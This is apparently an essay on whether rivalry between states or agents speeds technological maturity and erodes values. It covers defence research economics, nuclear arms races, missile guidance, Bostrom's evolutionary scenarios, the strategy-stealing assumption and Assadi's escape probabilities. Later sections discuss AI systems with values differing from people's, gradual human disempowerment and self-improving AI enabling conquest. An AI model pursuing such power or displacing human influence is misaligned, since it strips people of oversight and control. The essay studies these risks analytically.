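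This is a reason to expect selection to favour societies with broad technology. If Russia loses wars because it has too few electrical engineers, countries with many of them will tend to win. But it doesn't show that rivalry produced the engineers. In Ding and Dafoe's account, civilian industry drove the development of electricity, and armed forces had to adapt to it. The American army preferred direct current for its coastal forts but gave it up because civilian power companies had settled on alternating current. Before the First World War, an American army electrician earned about $40 a month, compared with about $100 for a civilian with similar skills.

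Rivalry builds a broad industrial base only if rulers understand that they need one and can wait for it. Some rulers have understood the need. After Perry's ships exposed Japan's weakness, its new government adopted the slogan "rich country, strong army" and built railways, schools and textile mills as well as arsenals. In 1931 Stalin told Soviet factory managers that the country was 50 to 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. Both governments could see what to build because the technology already existed elsewhere, whereas nobody in 1880 could have told a threatened government which uses of electricity would matter in 1914.

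It is harder to wait decades for a technology to mature. American factories did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, about forty years after the main inventions. Suppose a government believes there is a 5 per cent chance of a decisive war each year. A weapon that takes five years to develop has a 77 per cent chance of being ready in time, but a technology that takes 40 years has only a 13 per cent chance. The slower technology would have to be worth six times as much to justify the same expense. The more a government fears an early war, the more this calculation favours weapons over the industries that would eventually produce better weapons.

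### What defence research does for everyone else

Military research could also raise broad capability by accident, if civilian firms learn from it. Comparing funded and unfunded industries would be misleading, because governments may choose to fund industries that are about to grow anyway. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) instead use changes in defence research spending, which depend more on strategy than on the prospects of civilian industries. When a country's total defence research budget rises, they use each industry's usual share to predict how much more it will receive, so the predicted increase is far larger for aerospace than for food processing, whatever the commercial prospects of aerospace.

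In data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms, public research money attracted private money instead of replacing it. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 per cent, firms' own research spending rose by about 5 per cent. Private research also increased in the same industry in other countries, a kind of spreading that Tullock's contest lacks. Productivity improved too, but not by much. If defence research rose by one percentage point of an industry's output, the estimated effect was to raise the industry's productivity growth by less than a tenth, for example from 1 per cent a year to less than 1.1 per cent.

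Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, reach a less favourable conclusion about defence, finding little evidence that defence research produced any lasting gain in business productivity. They examined every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five American agencies, kept those that economic conditions did not seem to explain, and followed business productivity for 15 years after each. When an increase in non-defence research raised the government's accumulated stock of research by 1 per cent, productivity eventually rose by about 0.2 per cent, with the clearest gains after eight to 15 years. They estimate that non-defence research accounts for at least a fifth of the growth in American business productivity since the war.

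One possible explanation is that governments often classify military research, so others can't build on it. Another is that extra defence money goes mostly to developing and improving particular products, while extra non-defence money goes more to basic research and universities. But the estimates for defence are very imprecise, and the gains may take longer than 15 years to appear.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Moretti and colleagues compare industries, so they could miss the damage if aerospace firms hired scientists who would otherwise have developed medicines. Fieldhouse and Mertens look at the whole economy, which would include that loss, but they study only one country's history. They also found that private research rose after defence funding increased, but that firms later reversed that rise. Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico, whose work they discuss, found that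 increases in American military spending raised output and productivity in the long run, and attributed this to the share spent on research.

Fieldhouse and Mertens compare mostly secret work on weapons with mostly open work on other things, some of which the government funded to impress the world. Most of the additional non-defence money went to NASA, the American space agency, and much of NASA's growth came from the race with the Soviet Union to reach the Moon. Their results therefore do not separate research motivated by rivalry from other research. The Moon race supports the claim that rivalry can build broad capability, provided that the rivals compete at something they are happy to do in public.

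It also shows how such a race ends. American government research shrank relative to the economy from the late 1960s, largely because Congress cut funding for NASA and the Department of Defense. The United States had reached the Moon and could deter a Soviet attack with the nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers it had deployed, so Congress had less reason to pay for research. A government that wanted technological capability for its own sake would have had as much reason to fund research in 1975 as in 1965.

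Military spending can also be too high for its own purposes. *The Economics of War* (2026) describes a model in which some military spending makes an economy more productive, through research and experience in advanced industries, while too much makes it less productive through secrecy, misallocation and over-specialisation. If m is the share of output that goes to the military, productivity is proportional to 1 + φm − χm², where φ measures the benefit and χ the harm. But only the remaining share, 1 − m, is available for civilian investment. The part of growth that depends on military spending is therefore proportional to

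(1 − m)(1 + φm − χm²).

Suppose φ is 2 and χ is 5. Growth is highest when the military takes about 8 per cent of output, which raises this part of growth by nearly 4 per cent. Above about 16 per cent, the economy grows more slowly than it would with no military spending. The model assumes that the harm eventually exceeds the benefit, so it can't be used to prove this. With these values, rivalry would maximise capability only if military spending stopped at about 8 per cent. But in Tullock's contest, how much rivals spend depends on the prize and the number of rivals, not on what is best for growth.

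### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear arms race is the clearest case of rivals building something they would hardly want if they had no rival. The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and about 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, a fall of 83 per cent (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*). Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union broke up.

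States took apart more than 58,000 warheads when the contest between them eased, so they had not been accumulating destructive power for its own sake. An American warhead was valuable mainly for its effect on Soviet calculations. Japan's warlords similarly stopped improving guns once there was nobody left to fight. By contrast, a tractor or an antibiotic would have been as useful in 1995 as in 1985.

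The number of warheads is only a rough guide to capability. Kristensen and colleagues warn against comparing today's total with similar totals from the 1950s because modern forces are vastly more capable. Countries that dismantled warheads also kept most of the knowledge needed to build more.

But some of the knowledge gained in an arms race can be lost. When the United States set out to refurbish one of its warheads in the 2000s, it found that it no longer knew how to make one of the warhead's materials, code-named Fogbank. Government auditors reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the experienced staff had retired or left. Recovering the method took years. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends so much on personal experience that people could partly "uninvent" them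 by ceasing to practise. Suppose each round of a race adds 10 units of such knowledge, and people forget 5 per cent of the stock between rounds. The stock levels off at 200 units, and if the race then ends, half of it is gone in the time that about 14 rounds would have taken.

Many governments are adding to their arsenals again. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts about 9,745 warheads available for military use, and projects that the world total will start rising as Russia and the United States dismantle fewer old ones. The last treaty limiting those two countries' long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, and American advocates of new deployments cite China's as the reason, which fits the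 definition of an arms race well.

Most of this effort goes into replacing and improving weapons that the rivals already have. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces* that all nine nuclear-armed states strengthened their arsenals in 2025. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles with Sentinel, which is at least four years late and will cost about 81 per cent more than planned. Russia's new heavy missile, Sarmat, is more than eight years late. Russia has also tested a cruise missile with a nuclear engine, which it claims flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. The engine's reactor is unshielded, and few people would want such a missile flying overhead if they had no enemy to threaten.

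### Why missiles became accurate

Rivalry between the superpowers may explain why they built missiles, but it doesn't determine what kind they built. MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) examines how American and Soviet engineers made their missiles more accurate. Half of the shots from an early Minuteman, an American land-based missile of the 1960s, would have landed within about two kilometres of the target. For the MX missile of the 1980s, the distance was about a hundred metres. A different missile race might not have produced the same improvement.

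Whether such accuracy is useful depends on the target. Against a city, a nuclear warhead that lands a kilometre off is nearly as destructive as one that lands in the centre. Against a missile buried in a concrete silo, a warhead's effectiveness is roughly proportional to

Y^(2/3)/d²,

where Y is its explosive power and d is the typical distance by which it misses. Halving the miss distance is therefore as good as multiplying the explosive power by eight. The improvement from two kilometres to a hundred metres was as good as making the warhead 8,000 times as powerful. A country that only wanted to deter an attack by threatening cities had no need of this. A country that wanted to destroy the other side's missiles before they were launched needed it badly.

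MacKenzie argues that American demand for missile accuracy arose inside the country's own institutions. The Air Force favoured striking military targets, which gave it a reason to want better guidance. The Navy had presented its first submarine-launched missile, Polaris, as a weapon of retaliation against cities, and the office that built its missiles was long wary of demands for high accuracy. Charles Stark Draper, who ran the leading guidance laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, believed in ever more precise instruments and was good at persuading officers to pay for them. Because people expected accuracy to improve, they invested in improving it, which made the expectation come true.

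MacKenzie's best evidence against a natural path to accuracy comes from civil aviation. Airliners used similar navigation instruments, but once the error was down to about one nautical mile per hour of flight, airlines mostly wanted the instruments to be cheaper and more reliable, so the technology developed in that direction instead.

A determinist might answer, as Dafoe does about history in general, that such details disappear at a larger scale. The Soviet Union had different laboratories and a different military culture, and its missiles also became more accurate. This reply has some force, but no nuclear war tested whether the more accurate side would win, so no state was eliminated for having inaccurate missiles. Fear sustained the funding, while committees, laboratories and military services had considerable freedom to decide how to spend it. Kristensen and Korda describe something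 similar with Sentinel, where officials dismissed apparently workable and perhaps much cheaper alternatives before approving the new missile.

The guidance race also helped advance integrated circuits, the chips on which modern electronics depends. Draper's laboratory designed the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Apollo and Minuteman programmes were among the largest early buyers of chips. Their orders helped manufacturers learn to make chips cheaply and reliably. Civilian demand would probably have led to the same improvements eventually, so the race is better evidence that rivalry sped up the chip's development than that rivalry was necessary for it.

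### What rivals neglect

A technology that helps all competitors equally gives none of them an advantage, so competition may lead them to neglect it. Markó (2024), in *The Green Peace Dividend*, looked for this effect by tracking patents after unexpected increases in military spending. In 18 countries that produce many environmental patents, an increase of one percentage point in the military's share of the economy was followed by a 10 per cent fall in patents for dealing with climate change, while patents overall rose by more than 20 per cent. We would expect this pattern if military money increased research but drew researchers away from a problem that no country can solve alone.

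Among the NATO countries in this group, however, climate patents fell by 25 per cent and total patents by 17 per cent, so military spending may have reduced invention in general there. Markó describes the results as noisy, particularly for the larger group, and patents are an imperfect measure of military research because much of it is secret. The study supports the idea that rivalry changes what people invent, but it does not show whether rivalry increases or reduces invention in total.

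Rivals sometimes cooperate on something that benefits them both. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, and the United States later supplied much of the money and expertise. The last natural case was in 1977. The campaign was cheap compared with an arms programme, it brought both countries prestige, and neither could keep the disease out for good while it survived elsewhere. Yet during the same years a secret Soviet programme was developing smallpox as a weapon, and eradication made that weapon more dangerous because countries stopped vaccinating.

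### What an agent without rivals would decline

We can also start from the other side, with a singleton. Bostrom gives five reasons why a superintelligent one might leave some technologies undeveloped:

- It might foresee no use for the technology.
- The technology might cost more than it was worth, especially if the singleton cared little about the distant future.
- One of its final values might forbid that line of development.
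- It might fear that the technology would threaten its own stability, or make things worse if it collapsed.
- It might have made a binding promise not to develop the technology, which still held even after the promise had become inconvenient.

Rivalry weakens most of these reasons for leaving a technology undeveloped. A missile that can hit a silo is useful to a state whose enemies have silos, though a world government would have no use for it. A weapon too expensive to justify by its direct uses may still be worth buying if the alternative is defeat. Honouring a value that forbids some technology puts a state at a much greater disadvantage when a rival doesn't share that value.

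The danger of collapse shows the difference best. Bostrom's example is a world government that avoids weapons of mass destruction because they could cause havoc if it broke up. The Tokugawa shoguns reasoned similarly when they searched travellers for guns. The Soviet Union had the same reason for caution, but it also had an enemy, and it built tens of thousands of warheads. When it broke up in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The last three gave theirs up within a few years, but nobody could have counted on that when the Soviet Union built the weapons.

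The technologies that each route favours therefore overlap without being the same.

| | Useful against rivals | Little use against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Useful without rivals** | Electricity, computers, efficient factories, spacecraft | Treatments for rare diseases, ways to protect a shared climate |
| **Little use without rivals** | Missile guidance accurate enough to hit silos, nuclear-powered cruise missiles | Capabilities that nobody has a reason to want |

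Complete technology would fill all four boxes. An arms race gives people reasons to fill the two on the left, and the pursuit of technological perfection gives them reasons to fill the two at the top. Under the completion conjecture, the lower right box would also fill, because general advances would eventually make even neglected capabilities cheap to develop. If so, the technologies useful to both routes matter most, because better computers and factories lower the cost of everything else. A long race that improved them could bring a civilization close to maturity even if no racer was aiming for it, but a race that mainly improved technologies in the lower left box would not.

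The boundaries between the boxes can also shift. A singleton might want weapons if it thought it could meet another civilization, as Hanson and colleagues expect expanding civilizations to do eventually. And if one side wins an arms race outright, it may become a singleton. It would then inherit everything built during the race and could choose what to keep and what to develop next according to its own values.

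### Surviving long enough

A race might speed up technology and still make maturity less likely, because rivals could destroy themselves before they got there. SIPRI estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 nuclear warheads are on high alert, ready to launch from missiles at short notice. If each year carries a chance r of a war that permanently ends technological growth, and maturity is T years away, the chance of reaching it is

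(1 − r)^T.

Suppose a peaceful world would need 400 years to reach technological maturity and faces a 0.1 per cent risk each year of a catastrophe that would prevent it. Its chance of reaching maturity is 67 per cent. A world of rivals might need only 200 years, but if its yearly risk is 0.3 per cent, its chance is 55 per cent. Halving the time improves the chance only if competition less than doubles the yearly risk.

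Nobody knows these numbers, and a terrible war might only delay growth if the survivors could rebuild. The risk would also change over time, falling if new technology strengthened defence or rising if each new technology brought a new way to cause a catastrophe. But the calculation applies even to a race that rewards broad capability, spreads its discoveries and funds excellent universities. Rivals in such a race could do everything needed to complete their technology and still use some of it to fight a catastrophic war.

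## Do the winners keep the values they started with?

Suppose rivals avoid a catastrophic war, and their long contest produces a technologically mature civilization. How it uses its capability will depend on what its members care about by then, which the contest may also have changed. The people of Tarn dug canals to keep their pasture, which they wanted so that they could live pleasantly in their valley. If each generation gave up a little more of that pleasant life to stay ahead of Esk, their descendants might have excellent canals but no longer want the life the canals were meant to protect. This would be value erosion, the permanent loss of much of what people care about through competitive pressure.

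### Outsourcers and drudges

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes two ways this could happen while society kept growing more complex and capable. He mainly wants to undermine the belief that we can trust evolution to keep producing things we like, and he doesn't predict that either will happen.

Bostrom describes a scenario involving "uploads", which are human minds running on computers after a detailed scan of the brain. Engineers learn to split these minds into modules, such as ones for arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different minds. An upload that rents an excellent arithmetic module when it needs one is more efficient than one that does its own sums. Soon uploads also hire modules to put their thoughts into words, and eventually to make decisions about their personal lives. Those that insist on doing things for themselves are less efficient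 and gradually lose out. In the end there may be nobody conscious left. Bostrom objects to this outcome because such a rich and ingenious society would contain nobody who could benefit from it, not because its minds would be made of silicon.

In the other scenario the workers are still conscious, but they have lost most of what makes life worth living. Humour, love, games, art and dancing helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but may not help in future. The fittest worker might be one who does dull, repetitive work without a break, to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

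Bostrom admits that minds of roughly human size might turn out to be the most efficient, if modules work well only when engineers tailor them to each other. The economist Ronald Coase similarly argued in 1937 that firms hire employees instead of buying every task on the market because finding suppliers and bargaining with them is expensive. But the size of human minds is partly due to the limits of neurons and skulls, which computers don't share.

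The first scenario also requires more than unconscious labour. In his 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith distinguished between work, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. If parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' love directs it, and the children benefit. An upload could similarly leave all its work to unconscious modules and spend the proceeds on music and conversation. The world would become empty only if such owners disappeared or stopped spending on anything except more labour.

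### Preferences from an earlier environment

Bostrom thinks owners who spend on music are a product of unusual times. Hardly any men queue at sperm banks, as they would if they wanted above all to have as many descendants as possible. This is because evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, not a desire for reproduction itself, and contraception now lets them have sex without having children. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, selection would favour people who wanted large families or hated birth control.

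Culture could change faster than genes. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a Christian sect whose women had nine children on average in the mid-twentieth century. If all the children lived and stayed, such a community would more than quadruple each generation. But Hutterite families have since become much smaller, so a custom can fade even while selection favours it.

Uploads could reproduce without pregnancy or childhood. If one upload and all its copies copied themselves every week, there would be about 4.5 quadrillion of them after a year. No economy could keep up with that, because even settlers who spread in all directions at the speed of light would gain new space at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed, which exponential growth eventually overtakes. Average income would fall until uploads could barely pay for the computers they ran on, and those who spent anything on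 dancing would make fewer copies. Thomas Malthus expected something similar for human workers. On Bostrom's account, people have escaped it for two centuries because they reproduce slowly and don't especially want to reproduce faster.

Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as ways to show off one's qualities. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a signal of health that a sick bird couldn't fake, and people may write poetry, throw parties and land on the Moon for similar reasons. But much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need. Uploads might also have easier ways to prove their quality. Banks already rely more on account statements than on a customer's expensive watch, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make display even less necessary. Some displays also aren't worth preserving. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl,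 on the northwest coast of America, rival chiefs publicly destroyed enormous amounts of wealth.

### Falling behind without dying out

Bostrom calls those who keep their consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic agents", and points out that they could be outcompeted in two senses. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive, and even prosper, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero.

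Suppose eudaemonic agents start with half of all wealth and increase it by 1 per cent a year, while single-minded rivals increase theirs by 2 per cent. After 500 years the eudaemonic agents are about 145 times as rich as they were, but own only 0.7 per cent of the total. Bostrom thinks this would still be a disaster, because the rivals would have used up resources that could have supported better lives. Whether he is right depends on where the rivals' wealth came from. If they created wealth that the eudaemonic agents would never have created, nobody has lost anything. Bostrom accepts that unconscious robots which owned property could leave everyone else better off. But there is a real loss if the rivals took empty land or stars that the others would have reached later.

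The small share is also dangerous, because a group that owns 0.7 per cent of everything keeps it only as long as its neighbours leave it alone. Bostrom suggests that some eudaemonic agents might save themselves by joining the winning side in a war, if minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance. But people who expect to be overtaken may also give up their hobbies in advance. This would repeat the precautionary digging of Esk and Tarn, and it could erode values long before any rival took anything.

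### Competing now and spending later

All this assumes that caring about something besides winning is a handicap. According to the strategy-stealing assumption, it isn't, because agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do. The name comes from a proof about board games. In Hex, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy instead. The proof works because an extra piece never hurts the player who owns it. The assumption about values similarly requires that caring about something besides winning never puts an agent at a disadvantage.

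Paul Christiano applied the idea to people competing with AI systems that don't share their values in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposed that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the distant future, a group of people of similar size could find one that gave them about as much "flexible influence", which they could use later for whatever they wanted. He meant this as a premise for other arguments, not an established fact.

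Christiano explained why this might be true in an earlier essay, *Why might the future be good?*. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive, gather resources and fend off attackers, whatever they hope to do in the end. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will therefore compete with selfish rivals for resources before using them to make people happy. Christiano concludes that selection favours patience rather than selfishness.

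Suppose two families have equal fortunes and both earn 5 per cent a year. One spends four fifths of its income and the other spends one fifth, so their fortunes grow by 1 and 4 per cent a year. After a century the patient family is nearly 19 times as rich as the other, and this is true whether it is saving for a hospital or a palace. Shulman's settlers also delay spending on what they value, putting off good lives until they have claimed their galaxies.

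History doesn't look much like this, which Christiano attributed to two limits of living things. Animals and most organisations don't work backwards from distant goals, so those that like expanding tend to expand most. People also can't copy their values reliably. Children form their own, and a charitable foundation can grow only by hiring staff who slowly pull it towards ordinary opinions. Christiano thought machines might escape both limits. A commenter asked whether anyone would build such machines before competition had changed a great deal, and Christiano agreed that values could shift in important ways during the transition.

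Patient agents also have to stop saving at some point for their values to make any difference. Shulman's settlers can stop when no unclaimed galaxies are left within reach, but Esk and Tarn have no such endpoint. If each valley puts off its festivals until the other is no longer a threat, there may never be a safe year to hold one, in which case both would keep their values but live like Bostrom's drudges.

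Wei Dai raised a more practical problem when discussing the 2019 post with Christiano. People make mistakes about what they want and how to get it, and they may not understand a clever rival's strategy well enough to copy it. A rival might need only a temporary lead to deprive the future of much of its value. Christiano also worried that people who didn't care about the long term would hand their resources to an AI system that "seemed like a good idea at the time".

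### When copying fails

Carlsmith thinks the assumption may be false even for agents who are patient and make few mistakes. His hardest case is locust-like agents, which want only to grow and consume. If settlers could burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner, locusts would do it at once. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, even to make paperclips, would hesitate, because copying the locusts everywhere would leave nothing to use at the end. The locusts' gain depends on physics. If Sandberg is right that extra energy achieves little near the speed limit, they gain hardly anything.

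Moral constraints can also prevent copying, since a valley that refuses to poison wells can't imitate one that is willing to. The most effective way to run an economy might involve so much suffering that a good society would rather lose than adopt it. Free societies have done well for about a century, but Carlsmith considers this a small sample of possible political arrangements. A constraint may sometimes make up for the disadvantage it creates, for instance if a valley that keeps its promises finds allies more easily, but there is no guarantee that it always will.

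Agents who love something fragile have to protect it, and rivals can threaten it. The Tokugawa shoguns, for example, held lords' families hostage, which would have been useless against a lord who cared about nobody.

Some agents may have an advantage because they don't care what their successors value. Suppose careful founders check that every new colony shares their values, which slows their growth to 3 per cent a year. Careless founders skip the checks and grow by 4 per cent, but each year 2 per cent of the colonies that still share their values lose them. After 200 years the careless founders have about seven colonies for each one the careful founders have, but fewer than one in 50 of the careless founders' colonies still holds the original values. The careful founders' values are therefore about eight times as common as the careless founders', but most colonies hold values that neither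 group wanted.

Carlsmith concedes that his case is a little too easy to make, because he can search every possible set of values for one that gives a competitive advantage. Agents with exactly those values might never appear. But he also sees steady pressure towards such values, because competition could gradually lead people to love growth or weapons for their own sake. People who do may pursue them more wholeheartedly than people who only need them.

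### Bargaining with a rival that wants the race

In the first arming game, both states preferred mutual restraint to mutual arming, so both had a reason to want a treaty. Now suppose B enjoys arming and would rather have a rival to arm against than live in peace. A's payoffs stay the same.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 3 |

A and B both still arm, but no other result is better for both. If neither armed, A would gain two points and B would lose two. B isn't arming out of fear, so inspectors and promises can't help, and A can't set an example by disarming first.

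A might be able to pay B to stop if B wants land or wealth and not the contest itself. Suppose the two states would fight over 100 units of wealth, destroy 20 and end up with 40 each. Both would do better by dividing the 100 equally. But suppose each then earns 10 per cent a year, and B reinvests all its earnings while A spends half of its own on living well. After 50 years B is ten times as rich as A and has little reason to accept the old terms. A bargain with a rival that only wants to grow can prevent waste for a while, but it doesn't protect A's way of life unless it also limits B's growth. If B values burning resources for its own sake, A can offer only more resources to burn.

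### Economies and states that need people

Competition could also weaken human values gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if AI slowly replaced human work and judgement, without any AI system seizing power. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because economies, states and cultures can't function without them. If machines did the work better, both kinds of influence could weaken, and people's loss of influence over the economy, the state or culture could speed up its loss in the other two. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts a similar point about culture, which has had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. That requirement would disappear if nobody needed human labour.

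Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison, because they can pay their soldiers without taxing their citizens much. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect, so the comparison gives the argument only weak support.

In a published reply, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies notice what is happening to them, and people who are losing their jobs and influence organise against it. Jedlička thinks such conflict makes a smooth slide towards disempowerment implausible. The objection is good against a forecast in which nobody resists. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so people would have to act while they were still needed.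 A country that slowed down to protect its workers might also fall behind one that didn't.

People who no longer worked might live on shares in the new economy or on taxes from it. *Also very rough response*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions whether investors could buy a representative share of an economy changing so radically, and whether their property rights would remain secure. Both worries are about power, since shareholders whom nobody needs would still depend on others to enforce their claims.

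### Too little competition

Robin Hanson thinks weak competition is the greater danger. He argues that foragers developed norms against violence, boasting and forming factions, but that human intelligence grew mostly because people learned to evade those norms. War then drove most cultural change among farmers, and capitalism drove it in the industrial era. Since about 1900, Hanson argues, nations and then fast-changing culture have constrained capitalism, while no strong selection has acted on culture. Customs have therefore drifted, and a random change to a custom that works is more likely to harm it than to improve it.

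Hanson agrees with Bostrom that people's present preferences don't fit the conditions they live in. Bostrom wants to protect some of those preferences from selection. Hanson replies that they are changing quickly anyway, so a world government set up to protect them would be protecting something temporary. In his view, open inquiry and anything else unusual about modern civilization can last only as part of a set of customs that can compete successfully with others. He would extend capitalism to much more of life, for example by having investors pay parents to raise profitable children.

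Low birth rates are the clearest evidence for Hanson's view. He expects that insular, fertile groups such as the Amish may eventually replace the present civilization. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years. At that rate, they would equal the present population of the United States in a little under 200 years, though their growth may slow, as the Hutterites' did. The Amish also restrict technology severely, which they can do because a well-armed country protects them. Selection within rich countries may therefore currently favour people who want less technology, the opposite of what we would expect among unprotected rivals if the competitive argument is right.

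Even if Hanson is right that modern customs are maladaptive, that means only that they are unlikely to last. The norm against conquering other countries weakens selection among states, but few people would call it a mistake for that reason. Stronger selection wouldn't necessarily save open inquiry, because rivals might do better without open inquiry. Hanson hopes only that, with luck, some of what people now treasure would survive.

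### Did competition make people kind?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a more cheerful defence in a keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025. Plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight, yet no species has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, selection favours whatever can exploit it. Millidge thinks human values also came from competition. People who work together can beat people who work alone, so selection favoured affection, loyalty and the anger that makes people punish cheats. Societies later turned these feelings into ideals such as justice and charity.

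A standard model in biology supports part of this. Animals meet in pairs over a prize worth 2 points. "Hawks" always fight, and a hawk that loses to another hawk is injured and loses 10 points. "Doves" share the prize with each other but give way to hawks. Hawks do very well when they are rare, but as they spread they meet and injure each other more often. The two types do equally well when one animal in five is a hawk, so selection preserves a large majority of doves. At that point the animals average 0.8 points each, less than the 1 point they would get if they were all doves. If an injury took away fewer points than the prize was worth, hawks would take over completely.

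Millidge similarly says that competition produces cooperative values only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from each other, and a memory of who cheated. They also must not be able to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, or they would have no use for general rules such as "don't steal". Highly capable rivals might not meet these conditions. Millidge accepts that very intelligent machines might cooperate by constantly calculating, without having values in the moral philosopher's sense. Commenters on the talk add that an ally who finds you useful will leave when you stop being useful, whereas a friend might not.

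Human history also shows that the kindness competition produces can exclude outsiders. The Turkana warriors who punish cowardice among themselves cooperate to raid their neighbours' cattle. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, and the animals can't punish them for it. If the winners of a long contest had as much power over everyone else as people have over chickens, cooperation among the winners wouldn't protect anybody else.

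We should also be careful about using ourselves as evidence. People judge what competition has produced by values that, on Millidge's account, competition gave them. If it had produced creatures that enjoyed dominating others and living alone, those creatures might praise it for the same reason. Bostrom makes a related point about evolution. Even if it had ended in early extinction on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life arose, anyone able to consider the question would live on one of the others, with a long record of apparent progress behind them.

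Winning also doesn't show that the winners deserved to win. Bostrom imagines a plague that kills every mammal, which would show that the germs were fitter but not that their victory was good. The winners could still have some value, however. Carlsmith points out that even locusts would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, their world would be full of conscious beings, though nobody understands consciousness well enough to be sure. Whether those beings enjoyed their lives might depend on whether enjoyment helped them compete.

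## What could stop the process?

Esk and Tarn could stop digging canals against each other if one council ruled both valleys, if the valleys made an agreement and kept it, or if the ridge were so steep that neither had anything to fear. Assadi argues that the world could escape an evolutionary future in the same ways, through a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a lasting advantage for defence.

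A future is evolutionary if the world ends up very different, for a long time, from what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began. Such a future need not be bad. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody doesn't count, because the parties chose it. Competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as a market that a government keeps open to lower prices, doesn't count either.

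Most people today see more choice than selection around them, but Assadi gives two reasons why this might not last. First, incomes are now far above subsistence, but if there is a limit to the wealth that resources can yield, population growth could eventually bring incomes back down. Second, technology changes so quickly that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage. If technology stopped improving, the same customs could keep their advantage indefinitely, so the pressure on values might be greatest after technological maturity.

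### The chance that every escape fails

Assadi combines the three escapes in a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no lasting defensive advantage, given neither).

If these chances are 70, 60 and 50 per cent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21). It could be higher because an escape only makes choice possible. A world government, for example, might let competition continue. If competition continued in one out of five cases where an escape occurred, the total would be about 37 per cent.

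But 21 per cent is a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three escapes are missing. If rivals without them still had an even chance of ending up with something they would have chosen, this part of the risk would be 10.5 per cent. Assadi finds it difficult to see how else people could prevent an evolutionary future, which is a weaker claim than certainty. Competition might happen to favour what people want, or be too weak to change much, as with nuclear power. The figure also assumes that people survive, and would fall to 19 per cent if they had a 10 per cent chance of dying out first.

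The word "given" matters too, because distrust that prevented a world government would probably also make treaties harder. If that distrust raised the chance of failed coordination from 60 to 80 per cent, the result would be 28 per cent.

Assadi doesn't defend any particular figure, and mainly wants to show how confident someone would have to be to dismiss the possibility. To get the result below 1 per cent, we would have to be 99 per cent sure of one escape, or about 79 per cent sure that each would work if the others had failed. The escape also has to last. A world government that broke up after a million years would have covered only about a thousandth of the billion years that Earth may remain habitable.

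### One government for everyone

Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, because people have organised themselves into ever larger units, from foraging bands to nation states and international institutions. Assadi sees the same trend but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Governments might gradually hand over their powers, or a new ideology might unite them. Someone in 600 CE who wondered whether one state would ever control both the Middle East and North Africa would probably have thought of Persia and Byzantium, and would not have foreseen the rise of Islam.

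Conquest could also stop the process. To go from 15 to 95 per cent of the world economy, a country would have to grow about 108-fold relative to everyone else. This would take about 470 years if it grew 1 per cent a year faster than the rest, or 49 years if it grew 10 per cent a year faster. Assadi considers whether self-improving AI might produce such a lead, but notes that several countries might get such AI at nearly the same time. A smaller economic lead might be enough for conquest if one country learned to block nuclear missiles.

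A world government would still have to deal with competition among its own members. Bostrom considers how it could protect people who value leisure and friendship from rivals who only work. It could try to prevent such rivals from appearing. Error-correcting codes could stop accidental changes when digital minds copied themselves, but minds also change as they learn and acquire new abilities. Some people today would give up all their leisure to get ahead. To prevent every new variant, the government might have to ban experiments and freeze society, which Bostrom thinks would be bad in itself.

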